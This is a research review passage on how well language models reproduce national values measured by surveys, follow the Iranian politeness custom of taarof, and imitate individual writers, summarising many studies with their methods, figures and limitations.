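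The researchers looked for the main ways in which the countries differed, and on two of them the model fell outside the human range.

Two further tests were not about values. In one, the model chose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in Western countries more often pair hair with beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, the model gave ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal traits and activities, as Westerners tend to, and seldom mentioned family or social roles.

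### Moral norms in 55 countries

The probabilities that a model assigns to words can also reveal what it has learned about a country, without a questionnaire. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, gave models openings such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities of opposite endings, such as "right" and "wrong":

`moral score = log(P(approving ending) / P(disapproving ending))`

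A positive score means the model assigns approval a higher probability than disapproval. The researchers averaged the score over five pairs of endings and compared the result with the World Values Survey's figures for 19 topics in 55 countries.

GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the moral judgments of a group of English speakers when the prompt named no country. When the prompt named countries, the correlation with the survey was 0.41, or 0.35 if GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead. Even these lower figures may overstate how well GPT-3 imitates individual countries. Each data point combines a topic with a country, so a model could get a positive correlation by rating theft as worse than divorce and giving every country the same ratings.

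GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people in countries outside the rich West find wife-beating, political violence and the beating of children, as one would expect from a model trained on text that mentions those countries mainly in connection with violence. It also made rich Western countries and the rest look more alike on sexual morality than they are. It overestimated acceptance of abortion and casual sex outside the rich West, and underestimated acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage within it.

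Ramezani and Xu could not tell whether GPT-3's training data included too little text about these countries or mostly text written by outsiders. The two problems need different remedies, because adding more English text about Nigeria by people who have never lived there would help with the first but worsen the second.

### Country prompting in 2026

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested country prompting on four much newer models. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan, Hindi in India and English in Kenya. They compared four ways of asking. The first was to ask the question in the local language with nothing added. The other three each added a sentence in that language, in which the user either mentioned being from the country, told the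 model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

The researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and the real spread of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap compared with the plain English question. A negative number means the gap grew.

| | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
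|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question did little or made the imitation worse, so a model does not adopt a country's values just because someone writes in that country's language. Asking the model to predict people's answers worked best for every model except Claude, though Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions when asked this way. Grief-Albert and colleagues had similarly found that aligned models could estimate the opinions of American groups better than they could act them out.

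GPT-5.4's best prompt reduced its gap from 0.343 to 0.270, or about a fifth. The improvements look small partly because no prompt could close the whole gap. Each model gave one answer per question, which was compared with a whole country's answers. If half a country chose the first of four options and half the last, any single answer would be wrong by half the length of the scale on average.

The prompts helped most with countries far from the models' defaults. When the models were asked to predict an answer, the prompts helped three of the four most with Jordan, and helped none of them much with Britain, Canada or the United States. Qwen's predictions for those three countries were worse than its plain English answers. This fits GPT-4o's trouble with Finland. A model can apply a broad contrast, such as Jordan being more religious, but it does badly with small differences between similar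 countries.

All four models did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions, where knowing that a country is "traditional" doesn't help. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much people in India trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

Models built for a particular language did no better. When asked to predict the real answers for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the Arabic model Jais gave answers that moved slightly away from them, while GPT-5.4's answers moved closer by 0.114 on average. But Jais is much smaller, so this comparison does not show that training on Arabic text is useless.

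### Closer to the average, with less disagreement

Developers can also train a model on the survey itself. Ramezani and Xu did this early on with GPT-2, using sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". The correlation with the survey rose from 0.23 to 0.76 for countries they had left out of the training, but only from 0.29 to 0.51 for topics they had left out. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning how people in general rank the topics. The training also lowered the correlation with English speakers' judgments from 0.80 to about 0.7.

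A more serious cost is the loss of disagreement already seen in simulated American voters. In a country where 60% answer "yes" and 40% "no", a model that always answers "yes" will match a randomly chosen citizen 60% of the time. One that reproduces the real split will match less often:

`0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%`

Any score that counts matches with individuals therefore rewards the model for making the country unanimous.

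Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured this effect in six small models with downloadable weights. They described people from 14 countries by region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and had the models answer 31 survey questions as each person. They then trained the models on other respondents' answers and repeated the test. Every model's answers became more similar to the real people's, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

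The researchers also scored how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training, and below 11 after it. This score compares people across countries, so it does not isolate disagreement within one country. But human respondents used 3.6 different options per question on average, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7, which suggests a general loss of variety.

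The models did not always choose the most popular answer. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. This is better described as an error, because "trust somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on average, according to Zhang and colleagues' own figures. They interpret the models' choice as a safe middle option that is close to most people's answers.

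Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, studied disagreement within groups. They asked three models, one American, one Polish and one Chinese, how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10, 100 times for each of 63 kinds of people in the United States, Slovakia (in place of Poland, which had no recent data) and China. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of the real respondents answered 10. Bielik, the Polish model, answered 5 in 90% of its attempts. Gemma, the American model, answered 7 for almost everybody in all three countries.

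None of the three models did best at imitating people from its home country. Qwen, from China, did worst at imitating Chinese respondents because it usually answered 7 or 8, whereas 52% of them had answered 1. A developer's nationality seems to be a poor predictor of the values its model expresses.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained Bielik on the answers of the five groups it had represented worst, all of them American, leaving out every question about religion. Its error on the question about God fell by 16.8% for these groups. But the groups with the largest errors were now elderly people in China, so the training had partly shifted the problem to other groups. They also used only each group's most common answer as the training target, which teaches a model to answer as if everyone in the group agreed. They tested only one question, so their results give little evidence about how such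 training affects other values.

### Country, class and occupation

The loss of disagreement raises the question of whether a country is the right unit. A professor in Warsaw may have more in common with a professor in Stockholm than with a farmer an hour's drive away. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this with the European Social Survey, which asked 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel about their values and opinions. They put 47 of its questions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, without naming a country, and scored how closely each respondent's answers matched each model's.

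The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. Among religious groups, the gap in agreement was widest between Protestants and Muslims, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between Sweden, the country closest to the models, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was 0.09. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, so wealth, education and religion explained little of them.

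For every model, a respondent's country predicted agreement at least as well as 15 social characteristics combined. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation between individuals, depending on the model, so most of that variation had other sources. The best predictions using both kinds of information explained 28% to 43%.

The result also depends on which questions are counted as measuring values. In 21 of the survey questions, respondents say how similar they are to a described person, such as one who values tradition or adventure. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation in answers to these questions than in answers to the broader set, which also includes opinions on public issues. Those opinions partly reflect a country's politics and news.

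A prompt can also name an occupation instead of a country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five models with downloadable weights answer the ten map questions as people in 234 occupations. Nearly all the broader occupational fields fell on the self-expression side of the map, most of them near Protestant Europe, so a model told only that it was a nurse answered, in effect, as a Western nurse. Within that region, the answers given as auditors and risk analysts were more secular and less self-expressive than those given as designers and counsellors, and the answers for religious occupations were more traditional.

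Eren and colleagues compared these answers with those of whole countries, not with those of real auditors or nurses, so their results show that the models associate values with occupations, but not whether the associations are accurate. The associations matter because many users begin a prompt with "You are an experienced accountant" without intending to change the values in the answer.

### Whether survey questions measure anything stable

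All these results assume that a model's choice among fixed options reflects something more stable than the question's format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time. They took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the format. The options ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way, and the model had to reply either with a number or with the words of the option. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

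In an indirect test, the models chose between job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Their preferences changed depending on the number of points on the rating scale, whether they had to give reasons first, and whether the prompt called them a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

The clearest example concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and others made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country or another, and reported that it values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a similar ranking with a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking may still reveal a weak tendency that appears only when the model has to pick a side, but a forced choice cannot show that GPT-4o treats the lives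 as equal when given that option.

Khan and colleagues also question whether country prompting works at all. Even after a program had optimised the prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. They conclude that people in one country are a better stand-in for another country than a model is. This comparison may be too harsh, because a country's answers are averages over many people, which brings them closer to the middle of the scale and to each other. A single citizen, who like the model gives one answer per question, could also be further from the national averages than those averages are from one another.

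Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the method can err in both directions. He asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a score or explained their reasoning first. He also compared the most likely response with responses sampled from the model's probabilities, as in ordinary use.

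These choices could matter more than nationality. The average squared difference between the answers of Germans and Iranians was 0.069. When the model Mistral reasoned first and Libovický drew many responses, its answers differed from Americans' by 0.022, about as much as two Western countries differ. The difference rose to 0.188 when he took only its most likely response. Tao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, without reasoning, so the distances they measured could be misleading for the same reason.

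A model can also match a population's average answers while combining opinions in unrealistic ways. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but many hold one view without the other. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers went together across people and across repeated runs of a model. On his measure, any two of the human populations differed by 0.64 to 0.95, while the models differed from people by 1.1 to 2.1. When Mistral's averages were most accurate, its answers went together much too strongly.

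These studies have largely not tested whether the order of the questions affects the answers. Libovický gave the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones, and he notes that question order might change the results. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options but not of the questions. Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids this problem, but it also removes any pressure on the model to be consistent.

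In the method's defense, people's answers to surveys also change with the scale and the wording, which is why Khan and colleagues borrowed several of their variations from research on human respondents. The usual remedy is to average over many versions. Tao and colleagues did this with ten descriptions of the respondent and saw no systematic effect from any one of them, but they did not vary the format or order of the options.

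A better defence is that the Western lean appears under different conditions. Atari and colleagues found it with hundreds of survey variables and with a task about shampoo and beards. Wightman and colleagues found it with a different survey and with models from American, French and Chinese companies. They chose that survey over the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen the latter's questions and results in training, and because some political scientists doubt that its questions mean the same thing everywhere. The errors also usually favour rich Western countries, whereas format effects alone should produce errors in many directions.

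This defence supports the broad pattern but not the small differences between countries. There is strong evidence that GPT-4o's default answers are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, but only weak evidence that they are closer to Finland's (0.20) than to the Netherlands' (0.45), because reversing the answer options might change that order. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work does not make such tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results.

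Neither side has shown that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in ordinary use. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. For example, a model might correctly predict that most Jordanians consider God very important, and then advise a Jordanian user on a family quarrel without mentioning religion.

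## Following a Persian politeness rule

Surveys record what people in a country think is right, while etiquette concerns what to do in a particular situation, usually without anyone stating the rule. Taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness, is a hard test for language models because people often don't mean what they literally say. They make offers that they expect others to refuse, refuse things they want, and play down compliments that the other person then repeats.

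Suppose a taxi driver in Iran reaches the destination and says, "Be my guest this time." The passenger declines the offer and asks to pay. The driver may refuse the money again, and the passenger insists until the driver takes it. Both knew from the start that the passenger would pay, but the exchange let the driver show generosity and the passenger decline to take advantage of it.

An English speaker might say "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and get out. That would be polite in Britain or the United States, but the Iranian driver has now lost a fare and can't ask for it without admitting that the offer wasn't sincere. Insisting on paying is also safer for a passenger who isn't sure, because a driver who really wants to give a free ride can repeat the offer.

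### Building the test

Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built the first benchmark for taarof. They identified 30 types of it in 15 academic and cultural references and wrote short role-play scenarios. Each gives a place, two roles, some background and one person's opening line, and the model has to reply as the other person. A note that the model doesn't see describes the expected kind of reply. GPT-4 then wrote two variations of every scenario, for a total of 450, and five native Persian speakers reviewed them all. (The paper gives the number of originals as 100 in one place and 150 in another, but only 150 fits the total.)

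About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In the others it would be out of place, though the two kinds of scenario can be similar. In one scenario, a boss who is getting coffee offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. In another, an employee who has brought a traditional tea to a meeting offers it to the chief executive, who should accept because refusing could seem disrespectful.

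GPT-4 also marked the replies, using the expected answers, and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 50. Each scenario allows only one reply, so the test can show whether a passenger insists on paying but not whether he knows when to stop insisting. Some scenarios also don't fit Iranian culture well, such as one in which a professor at a university in Iran invites students to Thanksgiving dinner.

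### English and Persian prompts

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. With English prompts that mentioned Iran, the models gave the expected reply in 34% to 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof and in 76% to 93% of those that did not.

The higher scores on scenarios that don't call for taarof are not good evidence that the models knew when to leave it out, because a model that had never encountered the custom would do well on them just by being direct. Overall, the five models scored between 52% and 56%. A speaker who used taarof in every scenario, and used it correctly in the 70% that call for it, would have scored 70%.

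In the taxi, the passenger should accept a kindness gracefully under one norm and refuse it under the other, so a model that has learned both still has to work out which applies. The prompt included an obvious clue, the words "in Iran". When the researchers deleted them, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek stayed about the same, while Llama 3's fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5.

Language was a much stronger clue. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, accuracy in those that called for taarof rose by 33.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32.0 for DeepSeek (from 36.6% to 68.6%), 25.2 for Claude, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna. By contrast, Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking survey questions in the local language hardly changed a model's answers. A likely reason for the difference is that Persian conversations in the training text contain a lot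 of taarof, so a model that continues one will tend to use it. English text set in Iran often comes from foreigners, and questionnaires are not much like conversation in any language.

### Native speakers, heritage speakers and outsiders

Sadr and colleagues also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language who typically grew up elsewhere) and 11 non-Iranians.

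| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, English prompts | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Native speakers outscored non-Iranians by about 40 points where the situation called for taarof, but by only 9 where it didn't. Heritage speakers, who have lived with part of the culture, scored almost exactly halfway between the two groups on the harder scenarios. The groups are small, so the figures could easily change with other participants, but this ranking would be expected if people learn taarof mainly by living with it.

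The models scored about the same as the non-Iranians, although the models had presumably been trained on far more text about Iran than those participants had read. Some of the non-Iranians' mistakes came from following their own manners. In one scenario, a host offers a guest chocolate for the third or fourth time and won't take no for an answer. One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!", but an Iranian guest should now accept a piece, even without intending to eat it.

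Native speakers gave the expected answer about 82% of the time. The benchmark accepts only one kind of reply per scenario, taken from published descriptions, and Iranians don't always behave as those descriptions predict. The native speakers' score is therefore a more sensible target for a model than 100%. DeepSeek scored 68.6% in Persian, above the heritage speakers' 60.0%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers report human scores only for the original version of the test.

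### Polite replies that broke the rule

An automatic politeness classifier can miss violations of taarof. Sadr and colleagues ran one, Intel's Polite Guard, on Llama 3's replies. It rated 84.5% of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations of taarof. So at least 42.8% of the replies received one of those ratings despite violating taarof.

In one of these, a colleague offers some lunch and the model replies that it would love to try some. In another, a classmate praises the model's handwriting, and the model thanks them and mentions how much it has been practising. Both replies are friendly and would cause no offence in most English-speaking offices or schools. The classifier measures tone, but the model's mistake is accepting where an Iranian would decline.

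Models could also follow the norm for the wrong reason. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the other person was a man or a woman. GPT-4o followed the norm 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, while Claude followed it 46.4% of the time with women and 32.7% with men. When a female colleague offered GPT-4o some of her lunch, it declined on the grounds that men and women in Iran should not share food. Declining at first is correct, but the rule is the same for both sexes. The prompt also did not say that the model was playing a man. Some non-Iranian participants gave similar reasons, such as that men should carry the heavier bag.

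### Teaching Llama 3 to refuse

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and never divided variations of the same scenario between training and testing. The simplest method was to put 12 example exchanges in the prompt, one for each topic in the benchmark.

The other two methods trained the model itself on 532 labelled replies. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the good replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to raise the probability of the good one relative to the bad one.

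| Llama 3 on the test scenarios | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

DPO brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8% in scenarios that called for taarof, without making it refuse everything. But the second column covers only 27 scenarios, so DPO's gain there is just two more correct replies.

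After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave 46 correct replies out of 78, only one more than with the 12 examples. It scored 93.5% on the scenarios it had trained on, which suggests that it had memorised many of the replies instead of learning the rule.

Some replies marked as correct fit the scenario poorly. In one scenario, a friend offers to buy the popcorn at a cinema. After DPO, the model insisted on paying because "You're a guest in our home". GPT-4 marked this as correct because the model did insist, even though the friends were at a cinema. GPT-4 had also written some of the replies used in training, so the model may have partly learned GPT-4's version of taarof.

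Most of the remaining failures occurred when the rule required holding something back. For example, if a boss invites an employee with a seafood allergy out for sushi, the employee is expected not to mention the allergy straight away. The fine-tuned model instead offered to find a sushi restaurant without seafood.

### Scarce data or a deeper limit

If 532 labelled replies can nearly close the gap, the original failure may only reflect how little Persian conversation was in the models' training data. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) attributes the failure to this, saying the models had learned mostly from other languages and other expectations about behaviour. The results support a slightly different explanation, that the models must already have had much of the knowledge but the English prompts failed to bring it out. Twelve examples can't teach a model 30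 kinds of taarof, and translating a prompt teaches it nothing, yet each raised accuracy by 20 points or more in some models.

More Persian text does not reliably fix the problem, however. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small models on 81 Persian customs and superstitions. Each custom has one scene in which people follow it and one in which they break it. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to decide whether they followed tradition.

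| | Recognised correct behaviour | Recognised violations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% |
| Dorna2, the same model after further training on Persian text | 91% | 30% |

The Persian training lowered accuracy from 68% to about 60%, averaged over the two kinds of scene. Sakhaeirad and colleagues think the model learned to approve of any scene that contained a custom, because Persian writing mostly mentions customs with approval and seldom describes a guest failing to stand up. All seven models also did worse at applying customs to new situations than at recalling facts about Persian culture, by 21 points on average. The researchers wrote the questions themselves. They tested no model above 12 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

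*Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) examines a Persian construction that people use in speech but rarely in writing. The speaker uses a plural pronoun for one person, out of respect, and then breaks the usual agreement with it to show closeness. GPT-4 got the respectful plural right but missed the break in agreement, so it could express respect but not combine it with closeness.

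The fine-tuning result therefore suggests that nothing in principle stops a language model from learning politeness rules that somebody has written down. Every rule in the taarof benchmark came from a published description, and the training and test scenarios drew on the same set of rules. But whether a driver means his offer can depend on his tone, or on what happened the last time the two people met, and no set of written rules contains those details. Native speakers learn to judge such things by taking part, and a one-reply test can't measure that judgment.

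### Newer models and other countries' etiquette

The five models are now well out of date, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still relies on the 2025 taarof figures. Tests of etiquette elsewhere better show what newer models can do.

The most favourable results come from the Arab world. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 countries with quite different customs. For example, couples can hold hands in public in Lebanon, but this is discouraged in Egypt and Syria. Another language model scored the models' replies for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. Without special training, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.91 in English and 4.87 in Arabic, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.23 and 3.13. Training on the researchers' examples raised Llama's scores to up to 3.95 and 3.50, even though the test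 used different combinations of country and custom from those in the training examples. These results support the view that data and model size account for much of the problem.

Models did less well in a stricter comparison with human judgments. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well four leading models could estimate how people in 90 societies would judge 150 everyday scenarios. The models severely underestimated the differences between societies, and for many scenarios they only weakly predicted which societies were more accepting. They did better on kissing and flirting. Prompts in the local language helped modestly, much less than Persian had helped with taarof. The two results are compatible, since a model can give acceptable advice about one named country and still misjudge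 how far its norms differ from those of 89 others.

Stating the applicable norm before answering seems to help. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models, one that writes down the relevant norms and a small one that uses them to reply. On its own, the small model mentioned a relevant norm in 52% of its replies to a set of cultural questions. This rose to 77% with norms from a model trained for the purpose, and to 84% with norms from Claude Opus 5.5. Looking up the three closest entries in a collection of norms didn't help (49% to 51%), perhaps because the right norm was often missing from the collection, but also because a list of customs doesn't show which one matters in a situation.

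In ordinary use, a user's situation also emerges gradually. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in longer conversations with simulated users from East and Southeast Asia, who never state their taboos outright. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel and mentions that he will bring ritual items. The assistant drafts a contract clause that overlooks the fire risk from incense, and the father has to point this out. The model that judged the conversation still gave the assistant full marks for helpfulness.

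Models can also follow etiquette too strictly. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that they treat public courtesy as required in situations where people would let someone do what is comfortable, and that they follow gift customs more strictly than people do. A model with this habit might advise a visitor to Tehran to keep refusing a friend's offer even after the friend has made it clear that the offer is sincere.

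## Writing as one particular person

A model can learn news reporting or Persian taarof from many people's texts, but it can learn how one person writes only from that person's own texts, which may be a shelf of books or a few months of messages. Whether an imitation succeeds also depends on the reader. A stranger can judge only whether the text sounds like the right kind of person, while an old friend can compare it with years of the supposed author's jokes and arguments.

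### GPT-3 as Daniel Dennett

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) spent more than fifty years writing about consciousness, free will and belief. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, including whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. They collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones.

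For each question, judges saw these four answers and Dennett's, and tried to find his. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses by supposing that a judge either recognises the right answer or picks at random:

`corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)`

| Judges | Number | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 39% |
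| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% | 35% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | about 24% | about 5% |

The researchers had expected the experts to score 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. But each question included four of the model's answers, any of which could convince the experts. Across all ten questions, each machine answer drew about 12% of the experts' choices on average, compared with 51% for Dennett's.

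Blog readers did almost as well as the experts, which suggests that most of the advantage came from general familiarity with philosophy. Ordinary participants had a slightly different task, which was to pick the human philosopher's answer without needing to know who Dennett was, and they could hardly do it.

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors concluded that a fine-tuned model can write philosophical answers that even specialists find hard to tell from the real philosopher's. But *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* stresses that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine. These judges could only read short, finished answers. The questions also suited the model, because Dennett had published on such subjects for decades. The training text contained his opinions, so the model did not have to work out what he would think about anything new.

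### Novelists and their complete works

Novelists also publish a lot of text, but their readers care more about how they write than about which position they take. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with human imitators. In the study, 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing imitated 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

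For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Then they trained the model to turn each description back into the original excerpt. Because the description already supplies the events, the model only has to learn the wording. A large amount of text by one person helps mainly because the events vary much more across an author's work than the way the author tells them.

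The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage over the human imitation. The percentages in its first column are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| | Models given instructions only | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
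| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers usually rejected the models' passages, while the general readers saw no difference in style and somewhat preferred the models' prose. After fine-tuning, both groups favored the models' passages. Fine-tuning also removed many of the signs of chatbot writing, such as a high density of clichés. A detection program flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning changes the habits that the model acquired in alignment training, whereas a prompt has to work against them.

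Readers did not prefer the imitations of more prolific authors, so beyond a certain point, more training text made no difference. Fine-tuning and generating text cost between $25 and $276 per author, depending mostly on how much the author had published. The models were not simply reproducing the books, since the researchers left the original of each test passage out of the training data and found little overlap in wording.

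The human competitors were other people imitating the novelists, so the experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a talented imitator. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes creative-writing students who preferred imitations of Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez to the writers' own work, or could not tell them apart, but the published experiment did not compare imitations with the novelists' own writing. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one passage, following instructions that described what should happen in it. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model could imitate a novelist's choice of what to write about, which is also part of the work.

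### Ordinary writers and five samples

Most people have no collected works, and most users of a chatbot will paste in a few old emails at best. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with 400 people who had written news articles, work emails, posts on Reddit or personal blogs. Six models received five samples of a person's writing and a neutral summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. A program trained to recognise authorship then judged whether one person had written both the imitation and the original. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

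| Judged to be by the same person | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With five samples | 97% | 96% | 66% | 21% |
| With no samples | 94% | 86% | 53% | 10% |

On news, the model scored 94% without having seen any of the journalist's writing. Much of the apparent success in imitating individuals in news and email must therefore come from the genre or the topic, which the program also detected. In blogs, where people write more freely, five samples doubled the score, but only to 21%.

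Adding more samples to the prompt does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried between two and ten and saw little change. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts and got the best results with five. Samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. With emails, a second program that guessed the writer included the right person among its top five guesses 69% of the time when the samples were random and 36% when they matched the topic, perhaps because similar emails show less of a writer's range.

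In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) measured how closely such imitations match their targets. He had Qwen 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, write as 50 bloggers, and used another authorship program to score the similarity between collections of five texts. Two collections by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and two by different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's imitations scored about 0.50 against the blogger they imitated, so they were less like that blogger's writing than other bloggers' texts were on average.

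The samples had some effect, because the program could usually identify which of the model's texts imitated the same person. But the model's imitations of two different people resembled each other (0.858) much more than either resembled human writing. Sawant suggests that only further training would close the gap. This fits the results with novelists, but he did not test it.

Larger and newer models have not solved the problem. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six of them, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, reviews by 100 Amazon customers whose style was unusually consistent. Most of the models still struggled to imitate them. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than people repeat themselves. A program that measures similarity gives copied text a high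 score, so a high score does not always mean a model has learned a style.

### Replies that strangers preferred

For a case study called the *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included judges with knowledge of the writer's life, which authorship programs lack. A volunteer gave them about 72,000 private messages spanning about ten years and answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Five systems built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the same questions. Seven acquaintances who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six replies to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same with only a basic profile to go on.

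The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's own replies first most often. The strangers significantly preferred replies from a system that could look up old messages but had not been trained on them, the kind of system that did worst with the acquaintances.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The system that the strangers liked generated a reply that also leaned towards big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A stranger may find this reply more thoughtful, much as inexperienced readers preferred ChatGPT's poems, but a friend may know that the volunteer doesn't hedge.

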